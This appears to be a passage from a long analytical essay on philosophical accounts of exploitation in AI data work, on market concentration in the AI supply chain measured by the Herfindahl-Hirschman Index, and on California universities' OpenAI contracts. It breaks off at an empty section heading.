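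Hillel Steiner's condition is narrower, because he requires an earlier injustice. If a worker earns $2 an hour because someone wrongly took away their other options, the employer who benefits is exploiting that worker. If the only cause is a large number of applicants, the wage isn't exploitative, even if the employer could easily pay more. Robert Goodin disagrees, arguing that we must not press our advantage over vulnerable people, whatever made them vulnerable.

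Gabriel Wollner describes a structure as exploitative when people in certain positions have to take unfair advantage of others to maximise their revenue. This would fit an outsourcing firm that loses its contract if it pays workers more than its rivals do. Replacing its managers with kinder ones would achieve little. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, institutions that make people vulnerable do not profit from it. To apply a structural account to a particular contract, critics have to identify who profits, whether the vendor, the AI company or its customers.

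### Withheld pay and hidden footage

The theories disagree most about low pay. When applied to the other two contracts, they mostly reach the same verdict by different routes.

| Account | Pay below a living wage | Usable work rejected without pay | Undisclosed traumatic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marx | Exploitation if the firm profits and the worker must sell labour to live | Exploitation, since the client gets labour for nothing | Exploitation, but for the same reason as other waged work |
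| Fair price | Only if competition would raise the wage | Exploitation, since the price is zero | Exploitation, since the worker agreed a price for a different job |
| Basic needs and respect | Exploitation | Exploitation | Exploitation, since the firm disregards the worker's health |
| Domination | Only if the firm uses its power over the worker | Likely, since the worker cannot challenge the client | Likely once the worker cannot afford to leave |
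| Earlier injustice | Only if an injustice explains the low wage | Wrong in itself, as a kind of theft | Wrong in itself, as deception |

A client may fairly refuse labels that are wrong. But a client who keeps usable work without paying for it has taken someone's labour, and we can object to that without a theory of exploitation. Platforms might answer that workers accepted the terms when they registered, which has some force where the risk is predictable. A worker who knows that clients reject about one task in ten can treat this as a 10 per cent pay cut, and can allow for unpaid tests and waiting time in the same way if the platform discloses them. The dispute is then about low pay. But when the client alone decides what to reject and gives no reasons, the rejection rate can rise from one task in ten to three in ten, and workers cannot allow for that in advance.

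Recruits who are not told what content they will view have not consented to the job they actually do. By the time they find out, they may have given up another job or moved to a new country, as Daniel Motaung did, so leaving does not put them back where they started. Their decision to stay is therefore poor evidence that they would have accepted an honest offer. Some philosophers might call this fraud or negligence rather than exploitation, but it is wrong on almost any account. Honest advertising would end the deception, though recruits may still find it hard to predict how months of viewing such content will affect them.

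### The defence of sweatshops

Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* calls the places where data workers often work "digital sweatshops". Some philosophers and economists defend sweatshops in the clothing industry, and the same defence could be made of data work. Zwolinski (2007), in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, gives a careful version, arguing that most sweatshop workers choose their jobs, even if their options are very limited. Their choice is strong evidence that they consider the job their best option, so taking it away would probably harm them. They are also choosing how to support themselves and their families, and overriding that choice would violate their autonomy. Zwolinski concludes that, other things being equal, it is wrong for outsiders to remove the option.

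Zwolinski's argument does not require workers' choices to be fully free. He imagines a kidnapper who asks a captive which of two meals she would like. She did not choose to be there, but giving her the meal she turned down would be a further wrong. Similarly, the poverty that limits workers' options does not entitle anyone to take away the one they prefer.

The argument is most persuasive where a job pays more than the alternatives. Zwolinski cites a Nike plant in Serang, Indonesia, which paid 5,200 rupiahs a day in 1996, when a typical farm worker earned 2,000. The evidence on data work is less clear. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 47 of the 56 people who gave a figure earned $500 a month or less, while average earnings in Kenya were $590. That average may be well above what these workers could have earned elsewhere, so the comparison doesn't refute the argument. But it also doesn't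 show an advantage as large as the one Nike's workers had over farm workers.

Zwolinski does not claim that consent makes employers' behaviour praiseworthy, or even permissible. He understands exploitation as violating people's rights or threatening to, and he denies that anyone has a right to a certain level of pay. Low wages are therefore not exploitation in his view, but physical and psychological abuse is. So he would probably also condemn the rejected-work and hidden-content contracts, at least if the worker had a right to payment and to an honest description of the job. He adds that workers may prefer an abusive job to no job, so outsiders should be cautious about interfering. This argument does not apply to recruits who never knew about the footage, because they did not choose a job that included it.

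### The non-worseness claim

Defenders of low-paid work often rely on what Wertheimer called the non-worseness claim, which he rejected but Zwolinski has defended. Applied to the low-pay contract, the claim goes as follows.

1. The firm would do nothing wrong if it hired nobody in Nairobi.
2. The worker consents to the job.
3. The job makes the worker better off than having no offer from the firm.
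4. Nobody else is worse off as a result.
5. If an interaction is consensual, benefits both sides and harms no one else, it cannot be morally worse than a permissible decision not to interact.
6. Hiring the worker at $1.50 is therefore no worse than hiring nobody, and cannot be seriously wrong.

The claim exposes an apparent inconsistency. People condemn an outsourcing firm that pays $1.50 an hour, but not a university that has never employed anybody in Nairobi and so has done less for the people there. A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians points out that exploitation may instead be as bad as we thought, and neglect worse than we thought. If so, premise 1 is less secure than it looks.

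Critics usually attack premise 5. Some argue that a relationship creates new duties. A doctor may be free to turn down a new patient, for example, but must provide proper care after accepting one. Zwolinski doubts that employment creates a similar duty to pay more. He argues that employers are in no better position than anyone else to give money to the poor, and that the people we ignore matter as much as those we hire. In a later article, he and Benjamin Powell accept that relationships can create duties but argue that workers can waive them to get a job. But a worker may waive the duty only because there is no other job, and the dispute is about whether employers may take advantage of that.

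Faraci's *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (2019) puts more weight on fairness. He imagines an owner who pays an employee too little to live on but could pay more and still profit. Pointing out that the employee benefits from the job does not answer the complaint that the pay is unfair. The non-worseness claim compares the low wage with no job and leaves out the owner's third option, a better-paid job.

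If every attempt to intervene would lead the owner to withdraw the offer, outsiders can only choose between a badly paid job and none. Faraci therefore argues that the owner may be acting wrongly even though outsiders should leave the arrangement alone. Ferguson objects that it is inconsistent to forbid, in the workers' interest, a deal that leaves them better off. Faraci replies that this objection assumes only outcomes matter, when acting fairly may matter in itself. His position seems the most plausible for data work because it allows us to criticise the low-pay contract without concluding that anyone should abolish the job. It also suggests that where a vendor cannot pay more without losing its client, much of the blame belongs to the client, who can pay more.

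Other critics question whether the consent is valid. Having few options does not in itself invalidate consent, since a patient who will die without an operation can still validly agree to it. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* makes invalid consent central to its account and concludes that many standard examples of exploitation are not wrong, because the people involved validly consented. The objection that consent was invalid is therefore convincing against the hidden-content contract and much weaker against the low-pay one.

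### Whether better conditions would cost jobs

Defenders of sweatshops also warn that higher standards may leave workers without work. In data work, clients can move tasks to another country or give them to a model, as some developers have already done with ranking tasks.

The size of the risk depends partly on wages' share of the price. According to Time's figures, Sama's workers took home 11 to 16 per cent of what OpenAI paid. If Sama had doubled their take-home pay, passed on the whole cost and changed nothing else, its price would have risen by 11 to 16 per cent, or somewhat more with taxes. Some clients would accept that increase rather than train a new supplier, but many might not if the work were simple labelling that any vendor can do.

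Coakley and Kates (2013) argue in *The ethical and economic case for sweatshop regulation* that unregulated sweatshops harm workers, whether or not they also exploit or coerce them, and reject the assumption that workers benefit from a lack of regulation. If this is true of data work, standards could help workers as a group even if some jobs disappeared. Those who lost their jobs would still be worse off, which is a reason to raise standards carefully but does not show that the old pay was fair.

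The warning is a much weaker objection to paying for usable work and describing jobs honestly. A firm that tells applicants about violent footage may have to offer higher wages to fill its vacancies, but if so, it was previously saving money by deceiving them.

### What workers object to

According to Pidoux and colleagues, who include five members of the African Content Moderators Union, data workers object to the conditions of their work, not to the work itself. Of 63 people who answered a question about problems at work, 56 named low pay, 54 emotional stress and 52 fear of reprisals for speaking up. The union sent the survey to its own network, so happier workers may be missing. Even so, the most common complaint was low pay, the feature on which philosophers disagree most.

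The union also wants the public to recognise data work as a skilled occupation. All five members have university degrees. Pidoux and colleagues draw on the philosopher Axel Honneth's idea of a "struggle for recognition". Waelen and Deranty also use it, arguing that the various harms of AI labour are failures to recognise people as workers and as inhabitants of the poorer majority of the world. The idea explains some complaints that a pay rise would not settle, such as a contract that calls a moderator a customer service representative, but it is less useful for deciding what a fair wage would be.

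Workers' opinions do not determine whether a contract is exploitative, because people can be content with an unfair deal or unhappy with a fair one. But the union's members want the same work on better terms, which matches Faraci's third option. Anyone who proposes to help them by ending the work should take that into account.

### What "colonial" adds

Some critics call data work colonial as well as exploitative. They may mean that colonial rule left people with fewer options and that companies now profit from this. Whether a low wage counts as exploitation could depend on that history under Steiner's account but would not under Goodin's, although for Goodin the history might still affect who owes compensation.

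Profiting from a past injustice is not always wrong. In Zwolinski's example, a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down exploits nobody. An accusation of colonialism therefore needs evidence that the history affects the present terms of work, and that those terms are unfair. Pidoux and colleagues report that companies often choose outsourcing sites for cheap labour and historical ties, such as those between France and Madagascar. The link there is fairly direct, because French rule helps explain why people in Madagascar speak the language that French clients need. It is less direct when American and Chinese companies hire in Kenya, a former British colony. Colonial history explains little about why Venezuelans came to need data work during a recent economic collapse.

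"Colonial" can also describe power today, when companies in rich countries make the decisions and people in poorer ones bear the risks. Pidoux and colleagues use the related term "digital apartheid", which they credit to the AI security researcher El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi. They object partly because African moderators protect users elsewhere while platforms spend little on moderating content in the moderators' own regions and languages. That would be unjust even if the moderators earned good wages, so it is a separate claim from exploitation and needs evidence about where platforms spend their money. Without evidence of either kind, calling a badly paid task colonial only expresses stronger disapproval than calling it exploitative.

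## How concentrated the generative AI market is

The critics' second claim is that a few firms in the Global North control the market for generative AI. Concentration varies along the supply chain, where some markets are close to monopolies and others have a dozen competitors.

### How economists measure concentration

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares in per cent. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, the HHI is

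40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight, so the firm with 40 per cent contributes sixteen times as much as the firm with 10 per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. In this example the result is about 3.3, which is below four because the firms differ in size.

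American competition authorities use the index to screen mergers. When firms with shares a and b merge, the HHI rises by 2ab, so a merger of the two smallest firms in the example would add 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points. Under their 2010 guidelines, the authorities presumed a merger illegal if it raised the index by more than 200 points to a level above 2,500. The 2023 guidelines lowered these limits to 100 points and 1,800 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The Trump administration kept the stricter limits. In *Merger Guidelines* (2025), Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson told his staff that the 2023 guidelines still applied, and The Global Legal Post describes this as a joint decision with the Department of Justice. A market is therefore now "highly concentrated" if its HHI is above 1,800, which includes a market split equally among five firms but not six.

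A high HHI does not prove market power, which is the ability to keep prices above the level competition would allow, or quality below it. A firm may have a large share because its product is better. It may also be unable to raise prices, because new rivals would enter or a few powerful buyers would refuse to pay. A low HHI can also be misleading if the market is defined too broadly. Suppose ten chatbots have equal shares, which gives an HHI of 1,000, but only two of them comply with a country's rules on children's data. Schools there can choose between only two suppliers.

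### Chips and cloud computing

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the HHI at each stage of the AI supply chain and finds that concentration rises steeply towards the hardware.

| Market | Largest suppliers | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | Largest provider, 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Top three, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest maker, 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
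| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1 |

The Dutch company ASML makes the only lithography machines that can print the most advanced circuits onto silicon. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, does most of the packaging, which joins processor and memory chips into one working unit. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. A single company supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run models. Akimitsu gives no HHI for accelerators, but that share implies one of at least 7,400.

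Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, would be hard to displace even if a rival matched its chips. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, a study for the think tank cep, emphasise Nvidia's software, CUDA. It includes hundreds of tools that work closely with Nvidia's chips, and AI researchers use it by default. A developer who switches to another chip has to rework a lot of code. Google designs its own AI chips, but Küsters and Kullas find that Nvidia's dominance has grown since 2024. New chipmakers must spend heavily for years before they sell anything. According to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, established makers also benefit from economies of scale and from what they learn through production.

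The effect of a hardware monopoly on the price of AI depends on the hardware's share of the total cost. Servers account for about 60 per cent of the cost of owning a large AI data centre, according to Epoch AI figures that Akimitsu cites, so a 10 per cent rise in server prices would raise that cost by about 6 per cent. Gallium, a metal that some chips need, is such a small part of their cost that even a large rise in its price would hardly affect it, but a shortage could stop production altogether.

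Most developers rent their chips from cloud providers. Küsters and Kullas report that in mid-2025 Amazon had 30 per cent of the cloud market, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. The scale of investment makes it difficult for new providers to enter the market. According to the OECD, the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. A new provider also needs electricity, and a new American power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid. Customers who have moved their data to one cloud and trained their staff to use it find it expensive to leave. Providers can also bundle AI with services these customers already buy.

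Cloud computing's index of 1,410 is below the American threshold, but it covers far more than AI. Firms that only need to store files have many more suppliers to choose from than a developer looking for thousands of accelerators, so an index for AI computing alone could well be higher. The OECD also cites an estimate that the three largest providers had 74 per cent of the market in 2023, compared with the 63 per cent that Akimitsu uses. The difference probably comes more from how each source defines the market than from a real decline.

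### Data, models and applications

Data is still a barrier, though a smaller one than Zhgenti and Holmes expected in 2023. Developers now pay publishers for material they used to take from the web. Küsters and Kullas report that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp is worth over $250 million over five years, and that Microsoft paid the academic publisher Taylor & Francis $10 million. Anthropic settled a copyright claim by authors for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work. At that price, 100,000 books would cost a start-up $300 million, though the settlement compensated authors for past use and did not set a licence fee.

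Large developers can also learn more from their users, because popular chatbots receive more questions and corrections. This can help them improve their chatbots and attract still more users. But other developments make data easier to get. Competing vendors sell labelled data to any developer who can pay, and models can generate some of the rest. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model partly on 600,000 synthetic examples of reasoning. Küsters and Kullas rate competition problems in the data market as moderate and less worrying than those in the other markets.

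The main barrier to developing a leading model is the cost of training it, which the developer cannot recover if the model fails. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost $340 million to train. Spread over 100 million users, that is $3.40 each, but a developer with one million users would need to recover $340 from each. Larger developers therefore have a large advantage, unless a smaller one finds a cheaper method. DeepSeek did so with its V3 model, which cost $5.4 million to train by the same estimates, mainly because it needed far less computation. Training estimates often omit salaries and failed experiments, so the full difference may be smaller, but it is still large enough to show that cheaper methods exist.

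The market for applications is much easier to enter. A small company can build a tutoring program on a rented model without training its own. Reaching users is harder, because the large firms can put their own assistants into the search engines, office software and phones that people already have. Users who like an assistant may also stay because it has adapted to their preferences. They cannot transfer their conversation history to a competitor, so Küsters and Kullas suggest that dominant providers might have to let people export it in a form that other systems can read. Schools have similar reasons to stay with the software they already use.

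### Firms that operate at several stages

Separate figures for each market don't measure the advantage of vertical integration, where one company operates in several of these markets. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computing, trains models and sells applications. Integration can lower costs and make products work together better. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, acknowledges these benefits but points out that several competing models may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. A school could then choose among ten products and still be affected by one company's prices or outages.

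An integrated firm may also sell a model to companies that compete with its own applications. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) analyses how such a firm could hold its rivals back without cutting its prices. It could give them slower service, steer users of its assistant towards its own products, or reserve its best model for chosen partners.

A simplified example shows when a supplier would profit from slowing a rival's service. Suppose the supplier earns $2 a month in fees for each user of a rival's tutoring app and $10 for each user of its own. When it slows the rival's service, 100 users move to its own app and 300 move to apps built on other suppliers' models. The supplier gains 100 × $10 = $1,000 a month and loses 400 × $2 = $800 in fees, leaving it $200 better off. If 500 users had moved to other suppliers' apps instead of 300, it would have lost 600 × $2 = $1,200 in fees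 and been $200 worse off. The incentive is therefore strongest when the supplier's own app is very profitable and the rival's users have few alternatives. Besanson notes that software for routing requests between models weakens this incentive by making it easier to switch.

This theoretical model does not show that any supplier has behaved in this way, but restricted access does exist. In April 2026, Anthropic released one AI model generally and gave only selected organisations access to a more capable one, Claude Mythos Preview. Besanson treats such tiers as a possible way to exclude rivals, but a developer may also have good safety reasons for them, and outsiders would struggle to tell which motive matters more.

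Investments and long contracts can link firms almost as closely as common ownership. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) found published reports linking Microsoft and OpenAI in each of 48 months. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI has committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Even ASML, at the far end of the chain, bought about 11 per cent of the French developer Mistral. Such deals can help a young developer get money and computing power it otherwise couldn't, but they also give the investor a reason to favour that developer over its competitors.

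### Why estimates for models differ

Published estimates of concentration among AI models range from very low to high, because researchers count different things.

| Source | What the shares measure | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | Business relationships, 2022 to 2026 | 360 |
| Akimitsu | Leading models released in 2025 | about 490 |
| Akimitsu | Use through one platform, July 2026 | about 1,150 |
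| Du | Market for model services, early 2026 | 2,086 |

Cen and colleagues used software to extract relationships between organisations from about 13,000 public documents. A company's share is its fraction of all the relationships in the data, so a small trial can count as much as a contract worth billions. This way of counting explains much of the low concentration score, and Cen and colleagues say that shares of revenue would probably show more concentration. Their search started from 36 model developers, so it covers those firms' dealings best.

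They conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures conflict. The share of relationships held by the most connected tenth of organisations has grown. But 1/HHI, the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same HHI, has also grown, which indicates falling concentration. Both measures can rise when many small organisations enter, because the top tenth then includes more organisations. Together these may hold a larger share, even while the shares of the very largest fall.

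The figure of 490 has a similar weakness because it is based on counting models, so a model that nobody uses counts as much as the one behind ChatGPT. Measuring use is better, but Akimitsu's figure of 1,150 comes from a single day on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many different models. Its customers have chosen a product whose main purpose is to make switching easy. The data exclude people who open ChatGPT out of habit or use whatever assistant their university has bought, and concentration among them is probably higher.

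Du finds that the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration, fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 three years later. OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 per cent within 18 months. The combined share of the four largest firms fell from about 95 to 81 per cent. Du calls the result "moderately concentrated", which is correct under the 2010 US merger guidelines, but the current guidelines class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The datasets that Du describes cover prices, training costs and the features of models, not sales, so it is unclear what the market shares measure.

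None of the four figures measures what schools and universities buy. Du's comes closest to describing an ordinary commercial market, and it is equivalent to a market split among about five equal-sized firms. That supports the critics' word "few", but "monopolization", which Zhgenti and Holmes used in 2023, fits the market of that year much better than today's.

### Signs of competition

The number of language model developers rose from 9 to 47 between January 2024 and April 2026, according to the OECD, and the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. Over the same period, the price of using a model of a given quality fell by nearly 80 per cent.

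Entry alone is weak evidence of competition, because many of the 47 developers may have hardly any customers. The OECD therefore also counts the developers that offer the best quality available at a given price. Their number has risen from two to eight in three years, and they include both large technology firms and specialists. Most stay in that group for only a few months before a competitor overtakes them. This turnover is stronger evidence of competition, since a firm protected by high barriers would not lose its lead so quickly.

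Falling prices may reflect lower costs as well as competition, since even a monopolist would usually cut its prices somewhat if its costs fell. Du tries to separate the two. A statistical test places the sharpest change in the price trend in May 2024, when DeepSeek offered a model at $0.14 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). OpenAI released its cheaper and better GPT-4o in the same month, so the test cannot show how much of the change came from competition. A later case provides stronger evidence. OpenAI charged $15 per million tokens for o1, a model that works through problems step by step, and in early 2025 DeepSeek offered a similar model for $0.55. Du concludes that the higher price reflected market power. DeepSeek's more efficient design may explain part of the 96 per cent gap, but the gap is so wide that OpenAI's price could still have included a large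 profit margin.

The technology industry emphasises this evidence. RBB Economics' *Prompt (market) response* (2025) finds "vibrant competition", with specialists and integrated firms competing in the same markets and customers of all sizes using several suppliers. It finds no sign that large firms have shut out their rivals. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, commissioned the study. CCIA published another study, *Generative AI* (2026), in November. Jones (2026), in *New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive*, summarises it as showing that prices are falling sharply, leaders keep losing their position and start-ups earn most of the new revenue from applications.

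This funding is a reason to check the findings against other sources, which largely confirm them for models. Küsters and Kullas, who warned in 2024 that one winner might take the whole market, now say that models are notably more competitive than they had anticipated. The sources disagree more about what happens next. RBB sees no evidence that the earlier fears are likely to come true, while the OECD calls the market for models "highly oligopolistic" despite its dynamism and expects the risks to competition to grow.

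It gives several reasons. The firms that own chips, data centres and popular software can use them to favour their own models. If AI systems help to improve their successors, an early lead may become permanent. The largest firms can absorb rising energy costs more easily. Cheaper tokens may not make AI cheaper, because agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use many more tokens. If an agent needed ten times as many tokens as a chatbot, a task that cost $20 with the chatbot would cost $200 with the agent.

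The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) reports that large incumbents frequently buy AI start-ups, so successful newcomers may not stay independent. It also finds that firms with more AI patents have increased their markups (the difference between price and cost) faster than others, especially in information technology. This correlation may simply reflect firms' ability to charge more for good inventions. Wheeler's *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) warns that if the investment boom collapses, dominant firms could absorb their weakened rivals, as happened with the railways. The current number of competitors depends partly on investors' willingness to fund them, so it may overstate how many can survive.

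Having few leading firms can matter even if none dominates, because a small group can coordinate more easily than a large one. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust case, filed in September, accusing the four companies of harming their subscribers by jointly slowing AI development. Such a case would not be plausible in a market with fifty equal firms. However, this is only an allegation, and some people would welcome a slowdown for safety reasons.

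### Whether the Global North is in control

Chinese and American organisations produced most of the leading AI models released in 2025. Of 164 models, Chinese organisations produced 79, American ones 68, and those in all other countries 17, according to Akimitsu's analysis of Epoch AI data. Critics usually locate the controlling firms in the Global North, but Chinese organisations produced the most models.

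Akimitsu also calculates an HHI by country, treating each country as a firm. It rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 figure is based on only 23 models, but the shares for 2025 give about 4,000, still a clear increase from 2023. The market for models has thus become more concentrated by country, although on Du's figures it has become less concentrated by firm.

Chinese models that anyone can download accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, and American models for 33 per cent. Again, these figures may not reflect wider use, because OpenRouter's customers compare prices more carefully than most people. A typical European or American school probably uses an American product. Still, the figures suggest that firms outside the global North can compete.

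Whether the claim of Northern control over models still holds depends on whether China counts as part of the Global North or the Global South. Its government describes it as a developing country, and many writers count it as part of the South. In that case, the claim was reasonable in early 2023 but is now false. Others would put China among the powerful countries because its technology companies are so large, whatever its average income. Classifying China with the North keeps the claim true, but only by changing "North" to mean technologically powerful countries rather than rich ones.

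The claim holds up better for chips. The decisive firms are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, all of which are rich. The raw materials come from elsewhere. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's gallium, and it used this position in 2024 when it banned exports of the metal to the United States. A large share does not always bring such power. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines 73 per cent of the world's cobalt, which is used in batteries, including those in data centres, but China refines 79 per cent of it.

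Most countries in the Global North control very little of the generative AI market. Nearly all countries, including Finland and Kenya, import their leading models. Even Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, was worth only €11.7 billion in September 2025, when Nvidia's value was approaching $5 trillion. The OECD argues that importing countries can still become more productive by using AI, but will receive little of the profit from developing it. They are also exposed to price rises, service interruptions and export controls.

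Rich countries are less exposed to these risks because they can better afford to build data centres or pay for a second supplier. The OECD also notes that models work much less well in many languages than in English, so a school in a poor country may pay the same price for a worse product. These are differences between buyers, however. On suppliers, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the one critics make. A few firms in the United States and China lead in models, and a few firms in rich economies control the most important steps in making chips.

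### What open weights change

The Chinese models popular on OpenRouter are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Several companies can therefore offer the same model and compete on price, and the developer cannot slow down or withdraw a copy that somebody else is running. A university could keep its students' questions on its own machines and use the same version for as long as it liked. This makes it realistic for a consortium of universities to run its own models.

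Open-weight models also limit what developers of closed models can charge, because if a free model is nearly as good, customers will pay only for the difference in quality. RBB Economics considers this an important source of competition, and Küsters and Kullas agree that open models have become real alternatives. According to the OECD, open models also lower the cost of entering the market, since a newcomer can start from a published model. But the OECD warns that a developer may use a free model to attract customers to its other products.

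Large models need expensive hardware even when their weights are free to download. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, so a university would need at least nine accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model. V3 uses only 37 billion of its weights for any one token, which saves computation but not memory. Many institutions would therefore rent a copy from a cloud provider, which would probably run it on Nvidia's chips. Much smaller open models can run on a laptop, but they are usually less capable.

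A university that downloads an open model cannot tell from the weights who labelled the training data, what those people earned or what conditions they worked in. It also depends on the developer for improvements. Its copy will keep working, but if the developer does not release the weights of the next version, the university must keep using an ageing model, find another open one or pay for access.

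## How schools and universities come to depend on a few AI firms

Running an open model takes machines and staff, so schools and universities usually buy access to a finished product. The best-documented cases are in California. According to Local News Matters (2026), California State University (CSU), which has 22 campuses and more than 470,000 students, is OpenAI's largest partner in higher education. The University of California (UC), a separate system, signed its own system-wide agreement with OpenAI in November 2026. With each step towards these contracts, the universities gained something useful but became a little more dependent on their supplier.

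### From personal accounts to a standard tool

Students and teachers usually start using AI through their own accounts. CSU's chief information officer, Ed Clark, told LAist, a Los Angeles news site, that the better version of ChatGPT cost $20 a month, so only people who could afford it had access. UC gave a similar reason for its agreement. According to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026), UC also said that people across the university already used AI and would now do so on terms it had negotiated.

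A shared licence removes a real inequality, but it also makes a tool that students had taken up on their own the university's standard. In a 2025 CSU survey, 84 per cent of responding students said they used ChatGPT. *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026) reports that only about 47 per cent of staff and students have activated the accounts that CSU pays for. Keen users may have been more likely to answer the survey, but many students were probably using personal accounts, so cancelling the contract would not end their reliance on OpenAI.

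Suppliers also help to train staff. Under the UC agreement, campuses can use OpenAI Academy's AI courses and ChatGPT guides, and OpenAI will work with careers centres on how students can use AI in job applications. This saves UC the cost of preparing the material, but people who learn one supplier's features would have to relearn some of them after a switch. Training can cover several suppliers' products, though. In July, UC's head office began pairing staff who know more about AI with colleagues who know less, and the pairs can learn about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

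Institutions may also get AI through software they already use. UCLA, a UC campus, gave its students Google's Gemini chatbot along with a fuller version of Google's education software. Students didn't need a new supplier, and a rival now has to be good enough to make them leave a program they already have open.

The University of California's head office, the Office of the President (UCOP), has explained to staff in newsletters how to let ChatGPT search their Outlook email, draft replies and create calendar events. According to the newsletters, staff can also connect ChatGPT to Box, where the office keeps shared files, and save instructions for repeated tasks as "Skills". The office plans to build tools on OpenAI's models. To change supplier, it would have to reconnect its email and files and rewrite any tools it had built, whereas someone who uses only the chat window can open another website.

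Courses can become tied to an AI product. California State University, San Bernardino says its users can build custom versions of ChatGPT and share them within the university. A lecturer could probably copy a custom tutor's instructions into another chatbot, but would then have to test the tutor again.

California State University (CSU) has acknowledged, more plainly than most customers do, that it renewed its AI contract partly because switching would be disruptive. The *CSU AI FAQ* lists continuity second, after privacy, among several reasons for renewing, because staff and students already used the tools and would otherwise have had to "start from scratch". The first contract had lasted only 18 months.

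### What the Californian universities agreed

CSU signed its first contract without inviting competing bids, according to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026). The contract, published as OpenAI (2026), dates from January 2025 and covers two periods with very different prices. In May 2026 CSU renewed it for three years at $13 million a year, and it expects the number of users to grow to 675,000.

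The University of California (UC) has had a three-year agreement with OpenAI since June 2024, with two optional one-year extensions, according to UCOP's *OpenAI*. Campuses at first bought their own licences. UC Davis paid $240 a year for each member of staff who wanted one and later negotiated the price down to $144. The new agreement costs $1.2 million for the year from 1 December 2026. It covers more than 300,000 students and 265,000 staff, according to Faisal (2026) in *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex*.

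| Agreement | Users | Price | Per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSU, first half of 2025 | 40,000 | $1.92 million for six months | $8.00 |
| CSU, July 2025 to June 2026 | 500,000 | $15 million | $2.50 |
| CSU, July 2026 to mid-2029 | 675,000 expected | $13 million a year | $1.60 |
| UC Davis, staff licences | Bought singly | $144 a year each | $12.00 |
| UC, December 2026 to December 2027 | about 565,000 | $1.2 million | $0.18 |

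These products differ. In its second period, CSU could upgrade chosen users to the standard ChatGPT Edu for another $5.50 a month, bringing the price back to $8.00. Much of the apparent discount therefore came from buying a more limited version. UC Davis also accepted daily usage limits with its price cut. The cost per active user is also higher than it appears from the table. If 47 per cent of CSU's 675,000 expected users activate their accounts, CSU will pay about $3.40 a month for each active user.

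CSU's first contract did not renew automatically, so CSU could have left in June 2026. If it renewed and cut its licences by no more than half, OpenAI had to keep the price per licence the same. CSU could not leave early at will, but it could if, for example, OpenAI failed to remedy a serious breach or made the product materially worse, or if California's legislature did not provide the money. The renewal may have changed these terms.

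Both agreements have met resistance. By March 2026, more than 1,600 staff, students and alumni had signed a petition against renewing CSU's contract (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI*). In October, students at San Diego State University, a CSU campus, were still calling on the university system to cancel the contract (Hyson, 2026, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*).

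Faculty leaders at UC called the agreement "unwise", in the words of LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026). Susannah Scott, who chairs the Academic Senate's council, complained that the Senate learned of the final decision one hour before the public did. She acknowledged that her colleagues disagree about the agreement itself. They shared an objection to how UC made the decision, which could have arisen even if the supplier had little market power.

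Some governments have made similar arrangements for whole school systems. Estonia announced in February 2025 that it would give ChatGPT Edu to upper-secondary pupils, starting with about 20,000 pupils and 3,000 teachers that September. In December 2025 El Salvador and Elon Musk's company xAI announced a plan to bring the Grok chatbot to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. A government can bargain for every school at once, but if it chooses badly, no neighbouring school will be using a different product for comparison.

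### Prices and bargaining power

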